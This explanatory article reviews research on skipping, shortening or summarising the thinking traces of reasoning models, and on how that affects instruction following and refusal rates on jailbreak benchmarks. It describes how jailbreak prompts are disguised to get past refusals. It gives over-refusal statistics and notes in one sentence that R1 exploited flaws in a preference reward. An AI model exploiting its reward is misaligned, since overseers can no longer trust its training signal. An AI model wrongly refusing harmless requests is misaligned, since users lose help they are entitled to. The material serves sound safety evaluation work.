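# Skipping, shortening and summarising the thinking of reasoning models: effects on safety and usefulness

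## How reasoning models think, and how their safety and usefulness are measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long train of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the type well known in late 2024 and early 2025, mainly through their results in mathematics and programming. However, *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) compared several open reasoning models of early 2025 with the ordinary chat models they were based on and found that many had become worse at following instructions and at refusing harmful requests. One possible remedy is to reduce the thinking by skipping it, shortening it, summarising it, or choosing an amount for each query. Whether this restores helpfulness and safety without harming performance on hard tasks depends partly on how these models produce text and partly on what the tests of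 safety and usefulness measure.

### From prompt to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and the cycle starts again. *AdaptThink* (2025), a paper on training models to decide when to think, writes the probability of a response y with m tokens, given a prompt x, as a product over these steps:

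P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Two special markers show where the model's thinking starts and ends. The start marker is the last token of the prompt, so the model's first token is already part of its thinking trace. The end marker is inside the response, and everything after it is the answer. The response is y = r ⊕ a, where r is the trace, a is the answer and ⊕ joins two strings. In the default mode, full deliberation, the model keeps thinking until it generates the end marker itself.

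*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) states that each thinking token depends on the prompt and all earlier thinking, and each answer token depends on the prompt, the whole trace and the answer so far. The formula does not include who wrote a token, so if a researcher places words after the start marker, the model continues from them exactly as it would from its own. If the researcher places the end marker there, the model moves on to the answer, because that is what followed the end marker in training.

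Adding one word or token at the start of a reasoning trace can have a large effect on it. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding the word "To" after the start marker cut token use 4.4-fold on mathematics problems and made the traces terse and direct. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) examined how well traces follow instructions about their own form. Supplying one opening token from an example that followed the instructions made a substantial difference, and supplying more tokens, up to 64, added only a little.

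### How developers make these models, and why thinking costs money

Models learn to reason in two main ways. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a fairly pure case, R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics, coding or logic. Fixed rules rewarded correct final answers and correct use of the thinking markers, with equal weight. The algorithm then subtracted the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, divided the result by the group's standard deviation, and shifted the model towards the attempts that scored above average. No rule rewarded length, yet the traces grew steadily to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

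R1 itself went through further training stages, including one that rewarded helpfulness and safety. The safety reward was based on both the trace and the answer, while the helpfulness reward was based only on the answer. These preference-based rewards were used only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use encouraged the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

The second route is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, here on its thinking traces. It is much cheaper. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 800,000 examples from R1, 600,000 of them reasoning problems. The OpenThinker models were trained on 114,000 examples in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, and s1.1-32B on only 1,000. Distilled models are convenient for research because researchers can compare each one with the chat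 model it was made from. Zhao and colleagues had no such checkpoint to compare with QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained by reinforcement learning.

Thinking takes time and money because every token needs another pass through the network, and each pass must wait for the previous token. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, note that most studies measure thinking in tokens rather than seconds, because seconds depend on the hardware, the serving software and the size of the model. The number of tokens varies a good deal between models. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, s1.1-32B's traces averaged about 2,100 to 3,500 tokens across four benchmarks, against roughly 360 to 1,100 for R1-Distill-Llama-70B. They estimated that inference cost 250% more for s1.1-32B than for the chat model it was trained from. Some of this thinking is unnecessary,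 and DeepSeek-AI concedes that R1 overthinks simple questions.

### One question, four modes

Zero-thinking leaves the trace empty, so the model answers immediately. Less-thinking cuts the trace off early or replaces it with a very short one. Summary-thinking condenses the model's own full trace, and the model then answers from the condensed version. Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to condense the traces.

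*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with the query "How are you?". The first three rows below are based on this example, and the summary is invented to match.

| Mode | What stands between the markers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full deliberation | The model notes that the user is asking how it is, and that a friendly, helpful reply is in order | "How can I assist you today?" |
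| Zero-thinking | Nothing | "How can I assist you today?" |
| Less-thinking | One stock sentence saying that the question needs little thought | "How can I assist you today?" |
| Summary-thinking | "A greeting; reply warmly." | "How can I assist you today?" |

When a user sends only a greeting, the reasoning trace makes the response more expensive without changing the answer. Researchers are more interested in cases where the trace does change the answer, and they need benchmarks to detect them.

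### Measuring usefulness

Zhao and colleagues use four tests of helpfulness. MMLU-Pro contains about 12,000 difficult questions from many disciplines, and the score is the share of correct answers. LiveBench draws on recent material and refreshes its questions often, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. Zhao and colleagues use only its language, data analysis and instruction-following parts, leaving out mathematics, coding and reasoning. IFEval has around 500 instructions that a simple program can check, such as a minimum number of words. In MT-Bench, the model holds a multi-turn conversation and GPT-4o grades it from 1 to 10.

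On the tests of instruction following, a response scores zero unless it meets every requirement in the prompt. For example, one user asked for the first five steps for installing a toilet, followed by an exact closing sentence. R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave five sensible steps but added an extra "the" to the closing sentence, which broke the instruction. A drop on such a test is therefore real, but it may reflect less attention to form more than less useful help. None of the four benchmarks is mainly a test of hard reasoning. Researchers use sets such as AIME, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench to test that, and a mode that does well on a chat benchmark may still do badly on them.

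### Measuring safety takes two rates

Researchers usually measure safety with StrongReject and WildJailbreak. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) assembled 313 forbidden requests in six categories, including violence, fraud-like deception and hate. The requests are direct, and each has an answer that a grader can check. WildJailbreak, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), contains harmful and harmless queries, both plain and disguised. The disguised harmful queries are jailbreak prompts, written so that a model will not recognise or refuse them. Its test sets contain 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless disguised prompts.

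Harmless requests matter because a model can also err by refusing them. The harmful-compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out that a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Their test, *XSTest*, measures over-refusal with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and includes 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%.

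Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and then undergoes two different changes. The numbers are invented.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 5 | 155 |
| After change A | 90 | 5 | 185 |
| After change B | 90 | 50 | 140 |

Change A improved the model's judgement, whereas Change B mostly made the model refuse more, and it now makes more mistakes than before. The two changes would look equally good in a paper that reported only the refusal rate on harmful requests, because both raise it from 60% to 90%.

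*WildTeaming at Scale* trained one version of a small Llama 2 model on only the harmful part of its safety data and another on all of it. The harmful-only version looked safer because it complied with 0.2% of disguised harmful prompts, against 1.7% for the other, but its over-refusal rate was 54.4%, against 1.6%. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless score the safety of their thinking modes by refusal rates on harmful requests, without giving over-refusal rates alongside them. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports both and finds that thinking mostly reduces one error, harmful compliance or over-refusal, while increasing the other.

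### Two kinds of judge

The invented example assumes that every request ends in either a clean refusal or a full answer. Real responses are less clear-cut, and researchers have to classify thousands of them. Because human raters are slow and expensive, researchers use automated judges of roughly two kinds, those that count refusals and those that check for unsafe content.

The crudest way to count refusals is to search answers for stock phrases of apology. A better way is to have a language model classify the answers. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort answers to WildJailbreak prompts into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, the three classes used in *XSTest*. Any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate. A content judge instead classifies responses by whether they contain something harmful. Jiang and colleagues applied the safety classifier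 Llama-Guard to the trace and the answer together.

A refusal counter and a content judge can disagree about the same response. If a model agrees to a harmful request but then writes something vague and useless, the refusal counter records a failure and the content judge records a safe response. If a model works through harmful details in its trace and then declines, a refusal counter that reads only the answer marks it as safe, while a content judge that also reads the trace marks it as unsafe.

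Results for R1-Distill-Llama-70B differ widely between studies. On WildJailbreak, Zhao and colleagues found that it refused 28.25% of the prompts, while Jiang and colleagues rated 67.2% of its responses safe. On StrongReject, the refusal rate was higher than the safety rate, at 89.17% against 55.3%. Besides using a different judge, Jiang and colleagues used a sample of 250 WildJailbreak prompts and had the model always pick its most likely token. But the reversal is what one would expect if many answers to disguised prompts neither refuse nor do harm, and if many refusals of direct requests follow an unsafe trace. Jiang and colleagues found direct evidence for the second explanation, since 22.4% of StrongReject responses across the R1 family had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer.

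StrongReject's own scoring tries to combine the two questions. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. Souly and colleagues checked this rubric against 1,361 responses graded by people. Scoring responses by matching refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on the same 0-to-1 scale, while the rubric was off by 0.01.

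Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one family of jailbreak prompts at 96.0% success by phrase matching and 2.7% with a judge following StrongReject's instructions. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed merely restated the request. Judges that look only for harmful content also make mistakes, because a response can contain such content without giving the user what they asked for. According to *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), widely used GPT-4-based methods overestimate success by 27% on average. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled answers, and StrongReject's rubric matched the human labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other. That is good agreement, but an error of several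 points is still larger than some of the reported differences between thinking modes.

The choice of judge also affects comparisons of thinking modes. Zero-thinking removes the trace, so a judge that reads the trace and answer together has less text that could be unsafe, and the safety score can rise even if the answers don't change. This is a real gain if users can see the trace, but it may not be if the trace is hidden, in which case only scoring the answers separately can show whether safety improved.

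## What full deliberation costs in helpfulness and safety

Zhao and colleagues measured these losses by comparing four distilled reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. They released the study in March 2025, and a revised version appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. They ran every model on the six benchmarks described above, using its developer's official settings. GPT-4o graded the responses on MT-Bench and the two safety tests, and the rest were scored automatically against fixed answers or rules.

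The study also includes QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, but neither has a parent chat model to compare it with. DeepSeek trained R1 from a base model. Zhao and colleagues left both models out of the main results in the AAAI version.

Each cell below gives the chat model's score, then the reasoning model's. All scores except MT-Bench's are percentages. The last two columns are refusal rates, so higher is better in every column.

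| Reasoning model (chat model) | MMLU-Pro | LiveBench | IFEval | MT-Bench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 54.44 → 39.04 | 36.34 → 20.81 | 67.84 → 34.20 | 7.94 → 7.33 | 95.21 → 37.29 | 10.70 → 12.45 |
| OpenThinker-32B (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 67.07 → 58.13 | 53.85 → 45.47 | 77.26 → 54.16 | 8.32 → 8.16 | 95.00 → 46.04 | 13.30 → 5.80 |
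| s1.1-32B (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 67.07 → 43.77 | 53.85 → 34.42 | 77.26 → 37.34 | 8.32 → 7.98 | 95.00 → 49.38 | 13.30 → 4.90 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) | 70.54 → 71.57 | 60.30 → 54.09 | 89.83 → 76.89 | 8.11 → 8.03 | 95.63 → 89.17 | 19.50 → 28.25 |

Scores fell in 21 of the 24 comparisons. Instruction following fell most in s1.1-32B, from 77.26% to 37.34% on IFEval, a relative loss of 51.7%, although the paper's text gives 47.38%. The same model refused 49.38% of StrongReject's direct harmful requests, compared with 95.00% for the chat model it was trained from, and the two OpenThinker models refused even fewer. Conversation scores fell less. No model lost more than 0.61 points out of 10 on MT-Bench, and the drop was larger in the second turn than in the first. Changes on WildJailbreak were also small in absolute terms, mainly because the chat models already did badly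 on it.

R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the best results. Its one-point gain on MMLU-Pro means little, because Zhao and colleagues' scores for the same model in the same mode differ by up to 1.5 points between two tables. Its gain on WildJailbreak, from 19.50% to 28.25%, is too large to dismiss as a discrepancy of that kind. However, the study reports no over-refusal rate, so the model may simply be refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The safety losses are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a chat model that refuses 95% of harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that its reasoning version would answer.

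It is unclear why this model lost less than the others. It is the largest of the four, and a quarter of its training examples were general, whereas the other three were trained on reasoning problems. Zhao and colleagues recommend more varied training data, which is consistent with this pattern, but the four models differ in size and parent model as well as data, so comparing them cannot show which difference is responsible. Within LiveBench, R1-Distill-Llama-70B gained 5.20 points on data analysis but lost 10.68 on language comprehension and 13.42 on instruction following. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's training data, which contains a large amount of code-formatted text that resembles the tables in those tasks.

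### Why instruction following suffers

Zhao and colleagues propose that the trace covers what the user wants to know but not how the user wants it presented. Their example is the toilet request described earlier, in which R1-Distill-Llama-70B added an extra "the". The trace covers the water valve, the floor bolts and the old wax, but omits the closing sentence and the separators between steps that the user asked for. The answer still contains both, and the error was in copying one sentence, so the example only partly supports the proposal.

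Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, looked for the cause in a larger set of cases. They told models, mostly ordinary chat models, to think step by step before answering. Of the 13 models in their results table, 12 did worse on IFEval with this prompt, and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The researchers then read all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, a test with more intricate instructions. Thinking helped when an answer needed a particular structure, such as valid JSON, or an unusual choice of words, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on planning the content and overran a word limit, or when it added an explanation or translation that the instructions ruled out.

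They also measured attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Let C be the tokens in the prompt that state the constraints, A the positions of the answer's tokens, and a(l, t, j) the weight that layer l gives to token j when the model generates token t. The average attention to the constraints during the answer is

β(l) = (1/|A|) · Σ_{t∈A} (1/|C|) · Σ_{j∈C} a(l, t, j)

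and the attention drop is β without thinking minus β with it. The drop was positive in most cases. This alone proves little, because attention weights sum to 1 over all earlier tokens, so a trace of several hundred tokens will dilute the share of any fixed part of the prompt. The more telling result is that, in a small Qwen model, the drop was larger on prompts where thinking had made compliance worse.

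Hybrid models allow a cleaner test because they can answer with or without thinking using the same weights. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval in both modes on five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. Thinking lowered the Qwen3 scores by 0.55 to 3.52 points, raised three of the Hunyuan scores by 1.48 to 3.33 points and left the fourth unchanged. Although these average changes were small, between 10% and 24% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse.

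The switches follow a pattern by type of instruction. Senthil Kumar labelled nine types "Precision" because thinking consistently made Qwen3 worse at following them. They include avoiding commas, writing only in lower case and ending with an exact phrase, the instruction that R1-Distill-Llama-70B broke in the toilet example. Five "Planning" types, such as hitting a word count, mostly improved. The labels came from the Qwen3 results, but they also held for all four Hunyuan models, where Planning rose by 10.6 to 20.1 points and Precision fell by 5.3 to 9.6. The grouping is not universal, as Li and colleagues list wrapping an answer in quotation marks, a Precision type in Qwen3, among the instructions that thinking improves.

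Neglect in the trace may not fully explain why answers disobey instructions. Senthil Kumar scored how relevant each trace was to each constraint and found almost no correlation between relevance and obedience for Planning (about 0.02) or Precision (about −0.05). These scores are rough because they came from a small model built for search engines. Another experiment copied internal activations, computed while the model read the prompt, from the run without thinking into the run with thinking. At least one such swap repaired 52% of the Precision failures. Some of the damage may therefore begin when the model reads the thinking switch, before it has written any trace.

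Other tests show that the result depends on the task. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three checkable instructions attached. The best model, Qwen3-14B, obeyed every instruction on 50.71% of the problems, and s1-32B did so on 20.95%. Compliance is lower still for instructions about the reasoning trace itself. In *ReasonIF* (2025), fewer than 25% of traces complied, and compliance fell further on harder tasks. In programming, reasoning seems to help models follow instructions. *CIFE* (2025) tested 14 models on coding tasks with added requirements and found that reasoning versions met more of the requirements than their non-reasoning counterparts.

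Results on newer models are also mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.819 with thinking and 0.899 without it, while thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on the four tasks it had nearly mastered. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with ordinary instruct (chat) models on six benchmarks. The thinking models scored higher on four, partly because they recovered more often from their own mistakes (40.8% against 17.8% on MATH-500). They scored lower on the logic test LogiQA2 (54.1% against 58.4%).

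### Does longer thinking cause the losses?

Zhao and colleagues argue that overlong thinking is itself harmful. For five reasoning models on four benchmarks, they compared the average length of the traces on prompts where the reasoning model did worse than the chat model with the average on prompts where it did better. The traces were longer on the prompts where it did worse in 17 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs. On StrongReject, for instance, QwQ-32B averaged 1,181 tokens on the prompts where it did worse and 476 on those where it did better.

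The paper calls this pattern consistent, but two of the three exceptions are on IFEval, where both OpenThinker models wrote longer traces on the prompts they won. Some of the supporting gaps are tiny, such as 2,001 tokens against 2,055 for OpenThinker-32B on WildJailbreak. Four of the 17 supporting cells belong to QwQ-32B, for which the paper names no chat model for comparison. Excluding QwQ-32B, 13 of 16 cells fit the pattern.

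Long traces may accompany bad answers because hard prompts produce both. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on every easy prompt and 1,500 on every hard one, and fails only on the hard ones. Its failures will have traces three times as long as its successes, even if length does no harm. There is good evidence that difficulty lengthens traces. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave R1 questions about ordinary sentences and about garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong first interpretation. R1's traces tended to be longer on questions that fewer people answered correctly, with rank correlations of −0.54 and −0.60. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in all four combinations of model and dataset it tested, but could not determine whether the length caused the errors or reflected difficulty.

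On the safety tests, the decision to refuse or comply may determine the length of the trace, rather than the other way around. Once a trace reaches a refusal, there is little left to write, whereas a trace that reaches compliance may go on to work out the answer.

One way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare several attempts at the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) generated 16 traces per question and subtracted each question's average from its traces before looking for correlations. The share of failed steps correlated with accuracy more strongly than length did. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) made the same kind of comparison and found that length hardly mattered on questions the model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it sometimes solved, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt, and was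 lower for both longer and much shorter traces.

These studies measure whether answers are right or wrong, and the link with thinking length is even weaker for instruction following. Across 13 models and two benchmarks, Li and colleagues found that the length of the thinking had correlations of only −0.18 to 0.15 with how much it helped or hurt. In Senthil Kumar's data, longer traces went with slightly more success on Precision instructions (a correlation of 0.18), although these were the instructions on which thinking hurt performance. The length of the final answer mattered more, because a longer answer has more places for a stray comma or capital letter. When Senthil Kumar kept only pairs of answers of similar length, the Precision penalty shrank from 8.5 points to around 2.

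A more direct test is to change the length of the thinking deliberately. Zhao and colleagues shortened traces or removed them, while Fu and colleagues lengthened those of a small distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by adding "Wait" whenever it tried to stop thinking. As they raised the number of additions from two to eight, the model followed a steadily smaller share of its instructions. They also trained the same model further with reinforcement learning, using different limits on response length. A limit of 1,000 tokens raised full compliance from 17.14% to 19.05% but lowered the average mathematics score from 36.13 to 28.73. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, full compliance fell to 14.29% and the mathematics score rose to 39.82.

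So forcing a model to think for longer can do harm, at least in one small model. But another experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that the harm depends less on length than on how far the instructions are from the answer and what fills the space between them. When they added "Wait" at the end of the trace and then repeated the user's instructions, the trace got longer, yet full compliance by Qwen3-32B rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

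### Training or thinking?

Unlike its chat parent, a distilled model has had extra training and thinks before answering, so comparing the two, as in the table above, measures both effects at once. Running the reasoning model with an empty trace roughly separates them. In Zhao and colleagues' IFEval results, s1.1-32B scored 42.33% with an empty trace, 5 points above its score with full deliberation but 35 points below its chat parent's. OpenThinker-32B did worse without thinking than with it. For these two models, most of the loss in instruction following therefore remains when the thinking is removed.

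With an empty trace, OpenThinker-32B refused 88.54% of StrongReject requests, which recovers most of the fall from 95.00% to 46.04%. s1.1-32B recovered about a third of its fall. Thinking at answer time therefore accounts for a larger share of the loss in safety than of the loss in instruction following, but that share varies between models. These shares are also imprecise, because the models learned to answer after long traces and an unfamiliar empty trace may itself lower scores.

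Training can cause this kind of damage quickly. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 18,000 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B. The model's full compliance with instructions fell from 67 of 420 problems (15.95%) to 33 (7.86%), while its average mathematics score rose from 13.59 to 23.10. Reinforcement learning on mathematics without the traces lowered compliance less, to 10.48%, and adding a small reward for using the thinking markers raised it to 14.52%. The other three models they trained started at 10% or lower, so they had little room to fall. The trained models also think at length when tested, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of training, but it shows that the size of the loss depends on the training method.

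Measured losses are smaller when researchers switch thinking on and off within one model than when they compare different models. Zhao and colleagues found IFEval losses of 13 to 40 points between models, while Senthil Kumar found a loss of at most 3.52 points from switching thinking on. Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4 points lower on IFEval and 0.8 lower on ComplexBench with thinking on. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models grade emotional-support conversations. They first compared different models and concluded that reasoning made the conversations worse. They withdrew that conclusion after switching thinking on and off within 11 models and finding no significant decrease in any of them.

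Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 16 points when only its prompt changed, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also lost 8. Step-by-step thinking can evidently hurt a model that has had no special training for it, so training alone should not be blamed for such losses. Hybrid models, whose developers train both modes, seem to avoid most of this loss.

Part of the loss in helpfulness and safety arises at answer time, so reducing the thinking could recover that part, especially on safety. But Zhao and colleagues tested their reduced modes only on the same six benchmarks, none of which tests mathematics, coding or hard reasoning. Their results can show how less thinking affects instruction following and refusals, but not how much it hurts performance on the problems reasoning models were built for.

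## Skipping thinking altogether

Zero-thinking needs no training and no change to the model. The researcher adds the end marker straight after the start marker, so the first token the model generates belongs to the answer.

In full deliberation, the probability that a model gives answer a to prompt x is an average over all the traces r it might write:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

Zero-thinking replaces this average with a single term, P(a | x, ∅), where ∅ is the empty trace. The answer therefore depends on what the model has learned to write after an empty trace, and models differ in how much training they have had on empty traces. According to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also use an empty trace for their built-in non-thinking modes. The distilled models of early 2025 had no such mode.

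### An empty trace or a stock sentence

Zhao and colleagues left the trace empty, as did Jiang and colleagues. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled it with a stock sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." They also changed the user's prompt, so their comparisons measure the combined effect of both changes. In their published example, the prompt for the thinking mode asked for careful step-by-step reasoning, and the prompt for the no-thinking mode asked for the answer directly. *AdaptThink* later simplified the method by dropping the stock sentence.

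Tan and colleagues treat the empty trace and the stock sentence as two versions of one method, which seems reasonable for accuracy. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) compared answers given after zero thinking steps with answers to a prompt that asked for no reasoning. The overall averages were similar across 963 questions and six models, although the two methods may have succeeded on different questions. The wording seems to matter more for safety. When Jiang and colleagues supplied a short dismissive sentence (their LessThink mode), their smaller models' safety on jailbreak prompts improved much less than with an empty trace.

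Neither version stops a model from reasoning in its answer. In a logarithm example from Ma and colleagues, the model used 6,099 tokens with thinking and 373 without, and the shorter response still worked through the algebra. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) found that models can recover reasoning steps after a prefix has suppressed the trace. Zhu and Li describe three outcomes: the model answers directly, resumes thinking and writes a second end marker, or resumes thinking without writing one.

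*Thinking Inertia* (2026) therefore ranks four ways of suppressing thinking by strength. The weakest only turns thinking off. The second adds an instruction to leave out explanations, and the third an instruction to answer with no reasoning. The strongest supplies the start of the final answer, stopping just before the result, so that the model has to give the result next. The zero-thinking experiments on safety used a setting close to the weakest.

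### Two sets of safety results

Jiang and colleagues introduced their version, ZeroThink, in February 2025, and *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (2026) still used it as a baseline. They tested six models distilled from R1 on 310 StrongReject requests and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. Each cell gives the percentage of responses that Llama-Guard rated safe, first with full thinking and then with an empty trace.

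| Model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 → 95.2 | 48.8 → 92.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4 → 99.7 | 49.6 → 89.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6 → 99.7 | 48.8 → 96.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8 → 99.7 | 54.8 → 97.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5 → 99.7 | 57.2 → 98.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 98.8 |

A score of 99.7% means that one response in 310 was unsafe. The gains also held when Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 50 jailbreak prompts. For the 7B model, the share of prompts on which all five responses were safe rose from 28% to 84%.

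Some of this improvement is automatic, because Llama-Guard rated the trace along with the answer, and skipping thinking removes any unsafe content in the trace. But the answers themselves also became safer. When Jiang and colleagues rated answers separately from their traces under full deliberation, 63.5% of the R1 family's answers to StrongReject and 57.1% of its answers to WildJailbreak were safe. With ZeroThink, the six models averaged about 99% and 96%. The comparison is rough because only the full-deliberation figures include the full R1, but the gaps of more than 35 points are too large for that to explain.

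Zhao and colleagues tested zero-thinking on five models and measured both safety and helpfulness. Each cell again shows the result with full thinking first. The safety columns show refusal rates. A few starting scores differ slightly from those given earlier because the paper's tables are inconsistent.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | LiveBench | IFEval | MT-Bench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
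| OpenThinker-7B | 39.04 → 15.96 | 20.81 → 13.21 | 32.72 → 33.27 | 7.58 → 7.38 | 37.29 → 79.79 | 12.45 → 14.10 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 58.13 → 44.43 | 45.47 → 19.43 | 54.16 → 37.34 | 8.16 → 8.03 | 46.04 → 88.54 | 5.80 → 9.40 |
| s1.1-32B | 43.77 → 48.38 | 33.72 → 30.56 | 37.34 → 42.33 | 7.98 → 7.91 | 49.38 → 64.79 | 4.90 → 11.15 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.57 → 41.17 | 54.00 → 38.91 | 75.60 → 63.22 | 8.03 → 7.33 | 89.17 → 99.17 | 28.25 → 89.10 |
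| QwQ-32B | 72.94 → 48.24 | 68.64 → 51.58 | 75.60 → 64.51 | 8.51 → 8.57 | 95.00 → 98.33 | 10.65 → 59.65 |

Every model refused more of the direct requests in StrongReject. On jailbreak prompts, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B improved greatly, but the other three models still complied at least partly with more than 85% of the prompts.

### Why the results differ

R1-Distill-Llama-70B is the only model in both tables. Its two WildJailbreak scores differ by 39 points with full deliberation but by less than 10 with an empty trace. The gap probably shrinks because most of the answers become plain refusals, which both judges count as good.

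Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* that a model's safety score can vary widely with the measure used. Llama-Guard 3 classified 75.0% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to the harmful prompts in XSTest as safe, while a search for refusal phrases found refusals in only 33.5%. Two versions of Llama-Guard also gave scores 20 points apart on another benchmark.

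The samples also differ, but this matters less. Zhao and colleagues' WildJailbreak scores are multiples of 0.05 points, which is consistent with using the full set of 2,000 harmful prompts. Jiang and colleagues' sample of 250 gives a margin of error of about six points either way, far less than 39 points.

Skipping thinking raised OpenThinker-32B's score on WildJailbreak by 3.6 points and R1-Distill-Llama-70B's by 60.85. The gap probably comes from the models' training. It cannot come from differences in judging, since Zhao and colleagues scored both models in the same way. The OpenThinker models and s1.1-32B were fine-tuned only on reasoning problems, and the OpenThinker paper, *OpenThoughts* (2025), reports that this training eroded the safety Qwen2.5 already had. Skipping the trace could at best restore the behaviour of their parents, the Qwen2.5 chat models, which refused only 10.70%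 to 13.30% of these jailbreak prompts. Without thinking, all three distilled models scored within four points of their parents.

DeepSeek's distilled models also learned from 200,000 general examples. Two of those that Jiang and colleagues tested, the 14B and the 32B, started from Qwen base models without chat training, yet nearly all their responses were safe with an empty trace. Their refusals must have come largely from DeepSeek's own examples. Zero-thinking seems to reveal how much a model has learned to refuse without reasoning first, which may be a lot or almost nothing.

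This also limits what one can conclude from unsafe traces. In OpenThinker-32B, at least, the trace can't have been the main cause of unsafe answers, because the model still failed to refuse 90.60% of WildJailbreak prompts when Zhao and colleagues removed the trace. They call unsafe traces the primary cause because unsafe traces and unsafe answers usually occur together, as they did in 92.80% of the model's WildJailbreak responses when the trace was left in.

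The scoring rules complicate the StrongReject results. On that benchmark, Zhao and colleagues told their judge to count a response as a refusal if it gave the user no specific, helpful information. On WildJailbreak, any direct attempt at an answer counted as compliance, however irrelevant. A model that answers more vaguely without its trace would appear safer on StrongReject but not on WildJailbreak. Both OpenThinker models showed this pattern and also lost 14 to 23 points on MMLU-Pro, so some of their apparent gain in safety may come from reduced ability.

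### Refusing more than the chat model

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the chat model from which R1-Distill-Llama-70B was trained, refused 19.50% of the jailbreak prompts. With an empty trace, R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused 89.10%, so zero-thinking did much more than undo the effect of reasoning training on refusals. Zhao and colleagues present this as a success, and it may be one, but neither they nor Jiang and colleagues tested harmless requests in this mode.

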